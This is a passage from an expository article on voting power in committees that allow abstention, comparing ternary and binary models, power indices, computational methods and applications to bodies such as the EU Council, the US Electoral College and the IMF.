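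Parker also found that abstention allows distributions of power that no binary game can produce. D, E and F all have different amounts of power, which is impossible for three voters in a binary game. If nobody abstained in their committee, a motion would pass only if D and E both voted yes, and F would be powerless. In *Achievable hierarchies in voting games with abstention* (2013), Freixas, Tchantcho and Tedjeugang prove that every ranking, with or without ties, is possible in ternary games where each voter's yes and no have equal and opposite weights.

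In *Power theories for multi-choice organizations and political rules*, Pongou, Tchantcho and Tedjeugang (2014) study a class of rules they call linear. They prove that the influence relation and the two indices agree on all linear rules only if voters have at most three options.

When voters can give more than three grades, power indices can be equal even though one voter is more influential. For example, two examiners each give a candidate between zero and three points. The candidate passes with at least four points in total, or if the first examiner gives two and the second gives one. The first examiner is more influential because the candidate fails if those two grades are swapped. Yet each examiner is decisive for three of the other's four possible grades, and each has a Shapley-Shubik index of 1/2. The first examiner's advantage lies between the two middle grades, but the Banzhaf count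 compares only the outcomes of the highest and lowest grades. With three options, every comparison between two of them includes a yes or a no, so this cannot happen.

In *Influence relation in two-output multichoice voting games*, Siani, Tedjeugang and Tchantcho (2023) address these problems for pass-or-fail rules with any number of levels. They define new relations that fit the Banzhaf index's ranking of voters and are always transitive, so cycles cannot occur. They also determine for which games one of these relations agrees with both indices.

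### Which weight matters for which comparison

The gap between A and C seems odd because their committee has weights, and weights are numbers that can always be compared. Freixas and colleagues explain it by treating the three comparisons as separate replacement relations, each linked to a different weight:

- Between abstention and yes, the voter whose yes adds more is at least as influential.
- Between no and abstention, the voter whose no subtracts more is at least as influential.
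- Between no and yes, the voter with the larger difference between the weights of yes and no is at least as influential.

For example, if P and R both abstain and one of them switches to yes, the total rises by the weight of that voter's yes. The voter with the larger yes weight can therefore pass every proposal that the other can. In a weighted ternary game, each replacement relation ranks every pair of voters for this reason and cannot have a cycle.

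The full influence relation ranks every pair of voters if no voter has a heavier yes but a lighter no than another. Freixas and colleagues call games that meet this condition strongly weighted. A has a heavier yes than C but a lighter no, so the relation may leave them unranked.

The Security Council has no such conflict, and neither does the US Senate on an ordinary bill. A senator's yes adds one to the total and a no subtracts one. The vice president can only break a tie, so a yes adds one but a no subtracts nothing. The bill passes if the total is at least one. As Pongou and colleagues point out, a senator and the vice president are equally influential between abstention and yes, but the senator is more influential between no and abstention and between no and yes.

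### One number or two

The two-component index of Freixas and Lucchetti fits this double weighting because it has one number for the step between yes and abstention and another for the step between abstention and no. With a quota of one, A and B have counts of 4 and 0, and C has 0 and 5. A and B can therefore affect the result only by voting yes, which helps a proposal pass, and C only by voting no, which can stop it.

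Freixas and Lucchetti acknowledge that two numbers no longer rank all voters, since one voter can be ahead in the first and another in the second. This happens even when the influence relation gives a clear order. D has more votes than E and ranks above E in the influence relation, but D's counts are 4 and 1 and E's are 2 and 2, so neither is ahead in both.

D and E can each defeat every proposal that would otherwise pass, so E's higher second count also does not mean that E is better at stopping proposals. D's abstention is usually enough to defeat a proposal, so D has to vote no in fewer cases. The second count measures only how much a no vote adds to an abstention, not the whole power to block.

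Coleman's two measures can be calculated from the two step counts, and vice versa, but Coleman's are easier to interpret. With equal thirds, they never contradict the influence relation. The exchange argument for the Banzhaf count applies to each of them, because a voter's power to initiate depends on how many profiles pass with the voter's yes, and the power to prevent depends on how many pass with the voter's no. D ranks above E because D has more power to initiate and the same power to prevent. With a quota of one, A and C remain unranked because A has more power to initiate and C has more power to prevent.

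A single number for each voter's power is still necessary for some purposes, such as applying the square-root rule to the EU Council. To describe a committee, one can use the Penrose measure when the influence relation ranks two voters, because it puts them in that order at any common abstention rate. If the relation does not rank them, their order on the Penrose measure may depend on the assumed rate, and Coleman's two measures show what each voter is better at.

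## What extra options cost in computation and in assumptions

How two voters rank in power can depend on how often people abstain, as in the three-voter committees. The binary game leaves out abstention, so it needs no assumption about the abstention rate and has far fewer vote profiles to count. Researchers can usually calculate power without going through the profiles one by one, so the extra profiles are easier to deal with than the need to choose an abstention rate.

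### Counting profiles without listing them

The table shows the number of profiles for 27 voters, as in the EU Council, and how long a computer would take to check them all at a billion per second.

| Options per voter | Profiles | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 134,217,728 | 0.13 seconds |
| 3 | 7,625,597,484,987 | 2.1 hours |
| 4 | 18,014,398,509,481,984 | 208 days |

Generating functions make the list unnecessary. They are polynomials in which each exponent is a vote total and each coefficient is the number of ways to reach it. Steven Brams and Paul Affuso used the method for the Banzhaf index in 1976, and Freixas and Palacios extended it to ternary games.

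In the binary committee [3; 2, 1, 1], B and C each add zero or one vote to the yes side, so each contributes the factor 1 + x. The coefficients of their product, 1 + 2x + x², show that there is one way to reach a total of zero, two ways to reach one and one way to reach two. A has two votes and is decisive if the others' total is one or two, which happens in 2 + 1 = 3 ways, the count found earlier.

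With abstention, each factor has three terms. Take the committee of D, E and F again, in which they have three, two and one votes, a no subtracts a voter's votes, and a proposal needs a total of at least three. For D, multiply the factors of E and F:

(x² + 1 + x⁻²)(x + 1 + x⁻¹) = x³ + x² + 2x + 1 + 2x⁻¹ + x⁻² + x⁻³

The term 2x appears because E and F can reach a total of one in two ways. Either F votes yes and E abstains, or E votes yes and F votes no. The coefficients add up to nine, the number of ways two people can each choose one of three options.

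D adds three by voting yes and subtracts three by voting no, so D is decisive if the others' total is between 0 and 5. The coefficients for 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 2, 1 and 1, which makes five. For E and F, the polynomials are:

E: (x³ + 1 + x⁻³)(x + 1 + x⁻¹) = x⁴ + x³ + x² + x + 1 + x⁻¹ + x⁻² + x⁻³ + x⁻⁴

F: (x³ + 1 + x⁻³)(x² + 1 + x⁻²) = x⁵ + x³ + x² + x + 1 + x⁻¹ + x⁻² + x⁻³ + x⁻⁵

E is decisive at totals from 1 to 4, which gives four cases, and F at 2 and 3, which gives two.

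The same multiplication works for any abstention rate if probabilities replace the coefficients of 1. E's factor becomes yx² + t + yx⁻², where t is the probability of abstaining and y = (1 − t)/2 is the probability of voting yes. The Penrose measures are then (1 + t²)/2 for D, (1 − t²)/2 for E and t(1 − t) for F. One calculation covers every rate, including t = 0, where F has no power.

A rule with a participation quorum needs a second variable. For the Belgian chamber, the exponent of x records the lead of yes over no, and the exponent of z records the number of members present. Each member contributes the factor xz + z + x⁻¹z + 1, whose terms represent voting yes, abstaining, voting no and staying away. The product for all 150 members has 22,801 terms, while the number of profiles is about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

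### What makes the method fast or slow

The polynomial method saves work when many profiles have the same total. With 27 voters, going from two options to three multiplies the number of profiles by about 57,000, but the calculation takes only about four times as long, because the totals cover twice the range and each new voter requires two additions per total instead of one.

Large, irregular weights remove this advantage. If the weights are 1, 3 and 9, the 27 ternary profiles produce 27 different totals, from −13 to 13, so the polynomial has one term for each profile. E's polynomial above is a small example, since D has three votes and F has one. Exact population figures cause a similar problem in the EU Council, because few groups of states have exactly the same population. Rounding each population to a thousandth of a percent of the total leaves about 100,000 possible totals, but it may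 put a few groups on the wrong side of the 65 percent threshold.

A complicated description in terms of weights does not by itself make voting power hard to compute. The EU rule that combines eight weighted rules needs only two variables, the number of states voting yes and the number of people they represent, even with the clause that requires four states to block.

*Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series* (Kakimura and Terai, 2025) speeds up the binary calculation. Earlier methods needed a number of steps proportional to nq to find the Banzhaf index of all n voters with a quota of q. Kakimura and Terai multiply all the factors once and then divide out each voter's factor, so the number of steps grows like n + q log q. For the Shapley-Shubik index, they add a second variable to count the voters who have said yes, and the growth in the number of steps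 falls from n²q to nq log q.

The quota still appears in all these formulas. Calculating either index exactly is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no method can be fast for all weights, however large. When exact calculation is too slow, researchers can use random sampling, which also works for rules without weights and for any number of options. A million random profiles are enough to estimate a Penrose measure to within about 0.001. That error is too large for the estimate to be useful under a rule like unanimity in the EU Council, where the measure is only 0.000026.

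### What reversing a proposal settles

Machover justifies assigning equal chances to yes and no votes by the symmetry between a proposition and its negation. For example, a council can vote on keeping a tax or on abolishing it, and anyone who would vote yes to the first would vote no to the second. Without knowing what a proposal is about, we therefore have no reason to expect more support than opposition.

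Reversing the proposal swaps yes and no votes but leaves abstentions unchanged. The argument therefore shows that yes and no should be equally likely, but it is compatible with any abstention rate, whether voters never abstain or abstain nine times out of ten.

Machover and Felsenthal (1997), in *Ternary Voting Games*, give each of the three options a probability of one third. They rely on the principle of insufficient reason, which assigns equal probabilities to alternatives when nothing is known to distinguish them. They also suggest leaving the abstention rate open in the theory and using specific arguments or data to set it in each application. The Security Council and Bundesrat calculations above left it open by varying t.

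The principle of insufficient reason is a weak guide here because the probabilities it assigns depend on how the options are listed. In the parliamentary case, listing absence separately from abstention changed the measured power of voters in a three-member committee. The symmetry between yes and no does not depend on how the options are listed.

The relation between success and decisiveness used for the Bundesrat gives equal thirds no mathematical advantage. It holds at every rate, since a voter's chance of voting and getting their way is always y times one plus the Penrose measure. Freixas and Palacios state that success and decisiveness have a fixed linear relation across all ternary games only if all profiles are equally likely, which would make one third the only rate that preserves Penrose's link. But their counterexample for voting without abstention contains an error. Its binary projection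 is the committee [3; 2, 1, 1], and they give one of the two equal small voters a decisiveness of 1/8 instead of 2/8. With the correct figure, the relation holds.

### Deciding whether to vote before deciding how

Matthew Braham and Frank Steffen object both to the number one third and to treating abstention as a third option alongside yes and no. As Steffen explains in *Essays in the Theory of Voting Power* (2002), many rules count only the votes cast, so an abstainer is in the same position as someone who isn't there. Under British and German insolvency law, for example, the majority for a rescue plan is calculated from the creditors who vote. Braham and Steffen therefore use a two-stage model, in which each voter first decides whether to take part, and those who do then vote yes or no.

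The rule becomes a collection of binary games, one for each possible set of participants. With three voters, there are eight such sets. Suppose that a proposal passes if it gets more yes votes than no votes. A voter who takes part alone is always decisive. With one colleague, the voter is decisive half the time, because a tie defeats the proposal. With two colleagues, the share is also half. If each colleague takes part with probability 1/2, a voter who takes part is decisive 5/8 of the time on average.

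Steffen also argues that abstainers should not be credited with power, citing the political theorist Peter Morriss, who holds that an abstainer shows no interest in the outcome. The ternary version of the Shapley-Shubik index credits them with power. The objection is reasonable for a shareholder who throws the ballot away, but much less so for a permanent member of the Security Council that abstains to let a resolution through.

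In his reply, Machover accepts both models as legitimate and links them to two kinds of abstention. A voter who declares "I abstain" takes an active position between yes and no, like the Roman jurors who could answer *non liquet*, "it is not clear", and the ternary game treats all abstentions this way. A voter who stays at home or walks out abstains by default, which is how the two-stage model treats all abstentions. Machover considers the bundle of games a reasonable, though perhaps unnecessarily complicated, way to represent a rule.

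He also concedes that an abstention rate of one third lacks a solid justification and seems "unrealistically high". Applying the principle of insufficient reason to the first stage of the two-stage model gives a rate of one half, which he considers perhaps even less realistic.

Lindner shows that the two models differ less than the dispute suggests. If each voter abstains with probability t, a profile in which a of n voters abstain has probability tᵃ · ((1 − t)/2)ⁿ⁻ᵃ when voters choose among three options at once, and tᵃ · (1 − t)ⁿ⁻ᵃ · (1/2)ⁿ⁻ᵃ when they first decide whether to take part. These are equal. The probability is also the same whether voters make up their minds about the proposal before or after deciding to vote. The models differ in the value they suggest for t.

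Steffen's numerical comparison supports this. It gives A, B and C measures of 0.89, 0.11 and 0.11 in the ternary game and 0.94, 0.06 and 0.06 in the two-stage model. These are the values for a committee in which a proposal passes if A votes yes and B and C do not both vote no. (Steffen describes the committee by the weights 50, 25 and 25, but under a majority of votes cast those weights would give B and C 1/3 each in the ternary game.) In both models, A's measure is 1 − y² and B's and C's are y², so the results differ only because y is 1/3 in the ternary game and 1/4 in the two-stage model.

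Whether abstainers have power matters little for the Penrose measure. Braham and Steffen's definition counts a voter as powerful only when taking part, which multiplies everyone's measure by 1 − t. In the committee of three, the measure falls from 5/8 to 5/16. The ratios between voters stay the same if they all abstain equally often.

The analyst must also choose whether to assume that voters abstain independently. Steffen considers two cases. In the first, each voter has a separate abstention rate, drawn at random between zero and one, which gives the same result as a fixed rate of one half. In the second, all voters share one rate, redrawn for each proposal, so that some proposals interest nearly everybody and others hardly anyone. With three voters, the shared rate raises the probability of full attendance from 1/8 to 1/4 and lowers a participating voter's measure under simple majority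 from 5/8 to 7/12.

Steffen sees no a priori ground for preferring either assumption. Independence is itself a strong assumption about voters, because it rules out any tendency to abstain together. Evidence about a particular body can help decide between the two. In the Bundesrat, for example, coalition agreements give a reason to expect abstentions to cluster.

### When power approaches weight

Lionel Penrose suggested in 1952 that in large bodies where half the total weight is enough to pass a proposal, the ratio between two voters' power approaches the ratio between their weights. He gave no rigorous proof, and the claim has exceptions. Ines Lindner and Moshé Machover proved it for a class of binary games in 2004, and Lindner then proved a version with abstention, in which a proposal passes if it gets half the weight of the votes cast.

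The lead of yes over no among all the other voters is the sum of many small independent contributions, so its possible values follow a bell curve centred on zero. A voter with weight w is decisive if this lead is between about −w and +w. Doubling the weight doubles the width of that range, and because the curve is almost flat near its centre, it also about doubles the voter's chance of being decisive. Abstention makes the curve narrower and higher for every voter, so their chances relative to one another stay about the same.

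If S is the sum of the squares of the other voters' weights, the Penrose measure is approximately:

w · √(2 / ((1 − t) · π · S))

When all n voters have a weight of one and t is 1/3, this becomes √(3/(πn)), the figure Kurth found for large electorates.

The theorem has two conditions besides the threshold of one half. As the body grows, the weights may take only a limited number of different values, all positive whole numbers, and no whole number above one may divide all the weights that keep recurring. The second condition fails in a large assembly where every member has three votes except one, who has a single vote. The margin among the other members is always a multiple of three, so the single vote is decisive only when that margin is zero. As the assembly grows, this member's power approaches half that of a colleague with three votes, although the member has only a third as many votes.

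Lindner illustrates the result with the US Electoral College, treating each state and the District of Columbia as one voter. The 51 voters have about 2 × 10²⁴ ternary profiles but only 1,077 possible vote totals, so exact calculation is easy. The table compares the Banzhaf index with shares of the 538 votes, based on the 2000 census.

| | Share of votes | No abstention | t = 1/3 | t = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
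| California (55 votes) | 10.22% | 11.40% | 11.04% | 10.69% |
| Second-largest state (34) | 6.32% | 6.39% | 6.39% | 6.37% |
| Smallest states (3 each) | 0.56% | 0.55% | 0.55% | 0.55% |
| Sum of all differences from the weights | – | 2.6 points | 1.8 points | 1.1 points |

California's index is above its weight because S leaves out the voter's own squared weight. For California, this removes the largest term, so the lead among the other voters varies less and California is more likely to be decisive. The approximation still overstates California's Penrose measure, because 55 votes cover a wide part of the curve, which is lower away from its centre. At t = 1/3, it gives 63 percent instead of the exact 57 percent.

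Lindner reports that the tendency usually appears from about 15 voters if the weights are not too unequal, and more slowly if the quota is far above one half. Steffen, citing an earlier paper by Lindner, goes too far in concluding that abstention has an effect only in assemblies with fewer than 15 voters. The theorem concerns ratios, and the approximation still contains t however large the body is. Kurth's 22 percent increase in the chance of being decisive, for example, does not shrink as an electorate grows. Where an abstention counts as a no, the difference in absolute power can be far greater. In the Bundesrat, which has 16 voters, a large state's measure on ordinary motions falls by more than half when a third of the states abstain.

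Someone who only wants to know how power is shared may not need the richer model, even where the theorem does not apply. In a working paper, Lindner examines the voting weights planned under the Treaty of Nice for an EU of 27 states, with a quota of 74.7 percent. Germany had 8.52 percent of the weight but a Banzhaf index of 7.71 percent without abstention and 7.75 percent with it. Malta had 0.87 percent of the weight and indices of 0.95 and 0.97 percent. The two models give nearly the same indices, although both differ from the weights. Lindner treats abstention as a distinct option only for illustration, since the Council's rule counts it as a no.

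### When one voter is much larger than the rest

The two models can give very different results, even in a very large body, if one voter keeps a fixed share of the weight. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* gives a binary example in which one voter has 20 percent of the weight and many small voters split the rest equally. With a threshold of one half, the large voter's Banzhaf index is 48 percent with 50 small voters, 74 percent with 100 and 99.6 percent with 250, and it approaches 100 percent as the number of small voters grows.

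If all voters abstain with the same probability and only the votes cast are counted, the small voters decide the outcome whenever the large voter abstains, and each then has a real chance of being decisive. The table applies the bell curve to 250 small voters, each with 1.6% of the large voter's weight.

| Abstention rate | Large voter's Banzhaf index | Small voter's Penrose measure |
|---|---|---|
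| 0 | 99.6% | 0.00002 |
| 0.02 | about 79% | 0.001 |
| 1/3 | about 16% | 0.02 |

The large voter's Penrose measure is almost 1 in every row. But at any fixed abstention rate above zero, its Banzhaf index approaches zero as the number of small voters grows, the opposite of the binary result. Part of this effect comes from the rescaling, which adds up the tiny measures of many voters. But the ratio of the large voter's measure to a single small voter's also falls, from about 60,000 to 1 without abstention to about 1,000 to 1 at an abstention rate of 2 percent. A binary calculation can therefore be sensitive to a little abstention in a body with a dominant member, however many other members there are.

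### The case for two options and the case against

A good reason to keep the binary game is that its figures can be compared. Researchers have used it for decades, so they can compare a figure for today's EU Council with one for the Council of 1958. Ternary figures calculated at different abstention rates are not comparable in this way, and Steffen doubts whether it makes sense to compare a voter's power across the ternary and two-stage models.

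The binary game also requires fewer debatable choices, and more is known about it. The results described above about rankings, Coleman's measures and the Shapley-Shubik index hold for weighted binary games, but each fails for some ternary games. Where an abstention has the same effect as a yes or a no, the binary game also describes the rule correctly.

Leaving abstention out assumes that its rate is zero. The symmetry between yes and no supports that rate no more than it supports one third. Defenders of leaving it out can answer that the rate is close to zero in many bodies, including the Security Council if the observed rate of 2 percent is right. Yet even that small rate noticeably reduces the permanent members' advantage there.

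The stronger objection is that a binary game cannot distinguish between rules that treat abstentions differently, whatever probabilities are chosen. Machover and Felsenthal point out that every binary game can be regarded as a special ternary game, but not the other way round. Someone who starts with the ternary rule can still set t to zero to compare the result with older work, whereas the binary rule omits the information about abstentions from the start. The many wrong descriptions of the Security Council suggest that this omission easily goes unnoticed.

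Most recent applied work still uses two options, including the studies of EU enlargement discussed earlier. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, which also uses two options, calculates the Banzhaf index of all 191 members of the International Monetary Fund's Board of Governors for every threshold from 50 to 87 percent. Listing some 3 × 10⁵⁷ profiles would be impossible, so it uses a binary decision diagram, which merges partly completed profiles that lead to the same results. The United States has 16.5 percent of the votes but an index of 23.3 percent at a threshold of 50 percent. A threshold of 58 or 59 percent brings the members' power closest to their weights.

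Two options are enough to model the Fund's special majorities, because its Articles of Agreement define them as shares of the total voting power, so an abstention works as a no. Ordinary decisions require a majority of the votes cast, so abstaining differs from voting no. The United States is also large compared with the other members, which is when abstention can change relative power. A rough estimate with the bell curve puts its index about one percentage point lower if members abstain a tenth of the time, and about four points lower if they abstain a third of the time. The United States would still have more power than its weight suggests, but the threshold that best aligns power with weight might no longer be 58 or 59 percent.
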